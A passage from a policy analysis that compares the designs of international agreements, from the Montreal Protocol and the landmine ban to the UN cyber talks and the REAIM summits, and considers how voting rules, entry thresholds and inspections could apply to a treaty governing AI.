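- It took effect only once countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had joined, so the first to join did not have to act alone.
- Members could not buy the chemicals from countries that stayed out, or later sell to them, which made staying out expensive.
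- Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 they received money from a common fund.
- If members could not reach consensus, a two-thirds vote could tighten the limits on chemicals already listed. The new limits bound everyone, including those who had voted against.

Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and together they have phased out about 99% of the substances it lists. Governments report their own figures and scientists measure the gases in the air, but no international inspectors visit the factories. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action.

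The same pattern failed on climate change. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and added the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the United States never ratified the protocol, Canada withdrew from it, and world emissions kept rising. A few companies made CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas whole economies ran on fossil fuels. A framework convention makes limits easier to add once the main producers can accept them, but little in either case suggests that it persuades producers to accept them.

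### Leaving the consensus forum

In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them, because decisions required consensus. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Negotiators met in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for a delay and an exception for the Korean peninsula, and stayed out when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

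Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, were banned in the same way. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could not agree to start negotiations in 2006, so Norway invited willing states to negotiate separately, and 107 of them adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

These cases offer better evidence than the others that design matters, because many of the same governments dealt with the same weapon in two forums at almost the same time. On the 0-to-10 scale used for the autonomous weapons talks, the governments went from a text near 2 that covered everyone to one near 9 that covered only those willing to join. Politics also helped, because the Cold War had ended and a coalition of campaigners and mine victims had made the weapon notorious.

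More than 160 states joined the landmine treaty, and its members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. The clearest American example of restraint, a halt to exports, dates from 1992, before the treaty, so it does not support the argument that the treaty stigmatized the weapon even for outsiders. In 2024 the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

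A treaty without the main military powers can also lose members that border one of them. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never agreed to give up landmines.

Leaving has another drawback, as negotiations in 2011 showed. The United States wanted a CCW protocol on cluster munitions that was weaker than the Dublin ban but would have covered some of the large powers' stocks. About 50 states, most of them already committed to the ban, objected because they thought a weak rule would legitimize the weapon. The proposal failed, and those stocks stayed unregulated.

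### The UN cyber talks

The UN talks on cyber security have become permanent, but the norms they produced are not binding. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under one of them, a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure. That December, hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. No institution could rule on whether Russia had broken the norm.

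A larger working group, open to all UN members, finished in July 2025 after four years. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, identifies its major outcome as the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN body to continue the talks. The body holds a plenary every year and a review conference every five years, and two specialist groups meet in between, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

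Permanence protects talks from lapsing as the US–China talks did after the Geneva meeting, but it does not make them productive, as the ASEAN Regional Forum's 32-year history shows. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism on ICT security* reports that the Global Mechanism's first session, in March 2026, ended without an agreed agenda for its later plenaries after Iran and Russia asked for changes. Many governments want the Mechanism to work by consensus. Global Partners Digital (2026) warns that if members take this to mean unanimity, progress will be slow and results will be weak.

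At the first full plenary, in July, Russia emphasized the need for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Four months later, Russia opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. Western governments take roughly the reverse position on cyber security, partly because they suspect that Moscow would use a treaty to justify controlling online speech. Governments on both sides seem to choose the legal form that suits their interests on each subject, so a better procedure is unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

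### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Two efforts on military AI avoid the veto by letting each government decide whether to sign. The first is the U.S. Department of State's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, launched in The Hague in February 2023. It requires military AI to comply with international law and operate within a responsible human chain of command. Its ten measures include testing, training and safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch a system off.

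Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023. The total later approached 60, without China or Russia. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the State Department removed that sentence before opening the text to other governments. The remaining text rules out very little, since even the ability to switch a system off appears only as an example of a safeguard. The declaration also required little of the United States, whose own directive on autonomous weapons already contained similar rules. The endorsing states meet to compare practices, so the declaration counts as information exchange.

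The other effort is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Summit | States that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

The figures for the first two summits, and the American and Chinese positions, come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report published in Dawn, says instead that China endorsed neither of the earlier texts. It also reports that 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed the declaration. The list of signatories in *A Coruña Declaration*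 (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45.

The Seoul text came closest to a restraint because it described human control over the use of nuclear weapons as crucial. By the standard applied to the Lima pledge, that was a weak stated restraint, and the A Coruña text omitted it. An expert commission that the summits had set up wanted a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a network of experts, but governments adopted none of these. RSIS was not surprised, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals and new institutions cost money.

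The A Coruña text, REAIM (2026), says that "the time has come to take steps towards operationalization" of the earlier principles, but nobody has to report whether they have taken those steps. Signatories are to share information about national oversight only where consistent with national security, so outsiders can't tell whether any armed force now tests or uses AI differently because of REAIM. The summit also ended without naming a next host.

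The falling numbers suggest that optional signature has limits. It prevents one government from blocking a text, but nothing happens to a government that stops signing. Countries that did not sign at A Coruña faced no penalty, whereas those that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol lost their trade in CFCs.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Members | Decision rule | Standing staff | Inspection | Highest level reached |
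|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm rules and Vienna Document | 35 states, now 57 | Consensus | None at first | On demand, with a yearly quota | Verified restraint in the 1990s; not working now |
| ABACC | Argentina and Brazil | Both must agree | Yes | Regular, by a joint agency | Verified restraint |
| Montreal Protocol | All UN members | Two-thirds vote can tighten limits | Yes, and a fund | National reports and air measurements | Verified restraint |
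| Landmine treaty | About 160 states, without the largest military powers | Two-thirds vote possible in the negotiations | Small support unit | Fact-finding missions, never used | Stated restraint, with compulsory reports |
| Cluster munitions treaty | About 110 states, without the largest military powers | Two-thirds vote possible in the negotiations | Small support unit | None | Stated restraint, with compulsory reports |
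| UN cyber talks | All UN members | Consensus | UN officials | None | Stated restraint (2015 norms) |
| Political Declaration | Nearly 60 states, without China and Russia | Each government chooses | None | None | Information exchange |
| REAIM summits | 45 states endorsed the latest text | Each government chooses | None | None | Stated restraint in 2024, since dropped |

Consensus appears near both the top and bottom of the table, so it can't fully explain weak results. Each of the 35 states in Stockholm had a veto, yet they accepted inspections because the most reluctant state had changed its mind. The three designs that reached verified restraint all included the states whose conduct mattered most and let others check that conduct without seeing everything. But there are only eight cases, and the successful ones are famous partly because they succeeded, so this pattern can guide negotiators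 but may not always hold.

### A small agreement open to others

A few governments could make an AI agreement and invite others to join later. Rahman Yaacob, writing for the Lowy Institute, recommends that ASEAN take this approach, known as "ASEAN minus X". ASEAN already uses it for economic matters, and he thinks it would stop the most reluctant member from delaying the others in a crisis.

The result would depend on which governments started. If the 45 states that endorsed the A Coruña text wrote strict rules on AI, their agreement would resemble the landmine treaty, with many members but few of the main producers. The producers' absence would matter more for AI. A country that clears its mines makes its own fields safer whatever Russia does, but a dangerous model released by an American or Chinese company can harm people in any country.

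In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested a world agency on the model of the IAEA. An agreement that started with the United States and China would look more like ABACC, which may be the easier model to start with because it needed only two governments to agree. A joint inspectorate could also deal quietly with a data centre left undeclared through a clerical error.

The Montreal Protocol offers two further devices. Robert Trager and other researchers adapted one in 2023, proposing an international organization that would certify whether countries regulate AI safely. Members would refuse to buy AI products from uncertified countries or to sell them chips. This would penalize countries that stayed out, but American chip controls already restrict China's supply, so Beijing would probably see the plan as the same policy under another name.

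The other device is a condition that must be met before an agreement takes effect. Suppose the United States has 60% of the world's computing power for AI, China has 20% and everyone else has 20%. If the agreement takes effect once its members hold two-thirds of that computing power, the United States and a few allies can start it without China. If the threshold is 85%, the agreement binds no one until both countries have joined. Each then has a veto, but neither has to restrain itself first and hope the other follows. The condition does not address later cheating, so the agreement would still need inspections.

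### A treaty through the General Assembly

If the CCW's experts produce nothing binding by 2028, the UN General Assembly could open its own negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty by majority vote. Supporters already have the votes, since a large majority of the Assembly called for negotiations in October 2026.

The UN General Assembly has used a majority vote before to adopt a treaty that a few countries had blocked. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that worked by consensus. Within a week, the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia has not joined, and the United States signed it but has not ratified it. The Assembly also launched the negotiations for the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which no country that has such weapons has joined.

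An Assembly treaty on autonomous weapons would probably belong beside the landmine treaty in the table. It would commit many states that have no such weapons and put some pressure on those that do. Its supporters might also lose the chance of a weaker CCW text that Russia and the United States could accept, as happened with cluster munitions.

The threat of an Assembly treaty could be more useful than the treaty itself. On the 0-to-10 scale, a government whose ideal is 1 would accept a consensus text at 2 at most without the threat. With it, the government might accept a 4 or 5 to prevent a treaty at 8 that would hurt its reputation and arms exports. This works only on governments that care about the stigma, and Russia has given little sign that it does.

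### Protocols under a framework convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it leaves out national defence, so it is a poor basis for limits on weapons.

A worldwide convention could begin with shared research, as the ozone treaty did. The UN's scientific panel and the network of testing institutes already do part of that work. Protocols could follow on separate subjects, such as reporting incidents or testing models before release, and a government could join one without joining the others. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has the same structure, but that structure alone would not stop one country from vetoing new rules. For AI, the most valuable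 part of the ozone agreements is the rule that lets members tighten a limit by vote.

Suppose a protocol requires safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After two years, a company could build an equally capable model with about 1.1 × 10^25 calculations and avoid the tests. Lowering the threshold under an ordinary treaty would require each government to ratify the change, which can take years, whereas a vote under the Montreal rule would bind every member within about six months.

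The United States would object to letting other countries vote on its companies' obligations. The original Montreal rule addressed this kind of objection by requiring the two-thirds majority to also represent at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals. If AI votes were similarly weighted by computing power, and the United States held 60 percent, China 20 percent and the other members 20 percent, the United States could never be outvoted. China could be, so it would have no reason to join.

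In 1990 the ozone treaty's members replaced the consumption test with separate majorities for richer and poorer countries, so that neither group could impose a limit on the other. An AI protocol could similarly require the consent of the United States, China, and two-thirds of the other members. Those other members would give up their individual vetoes.
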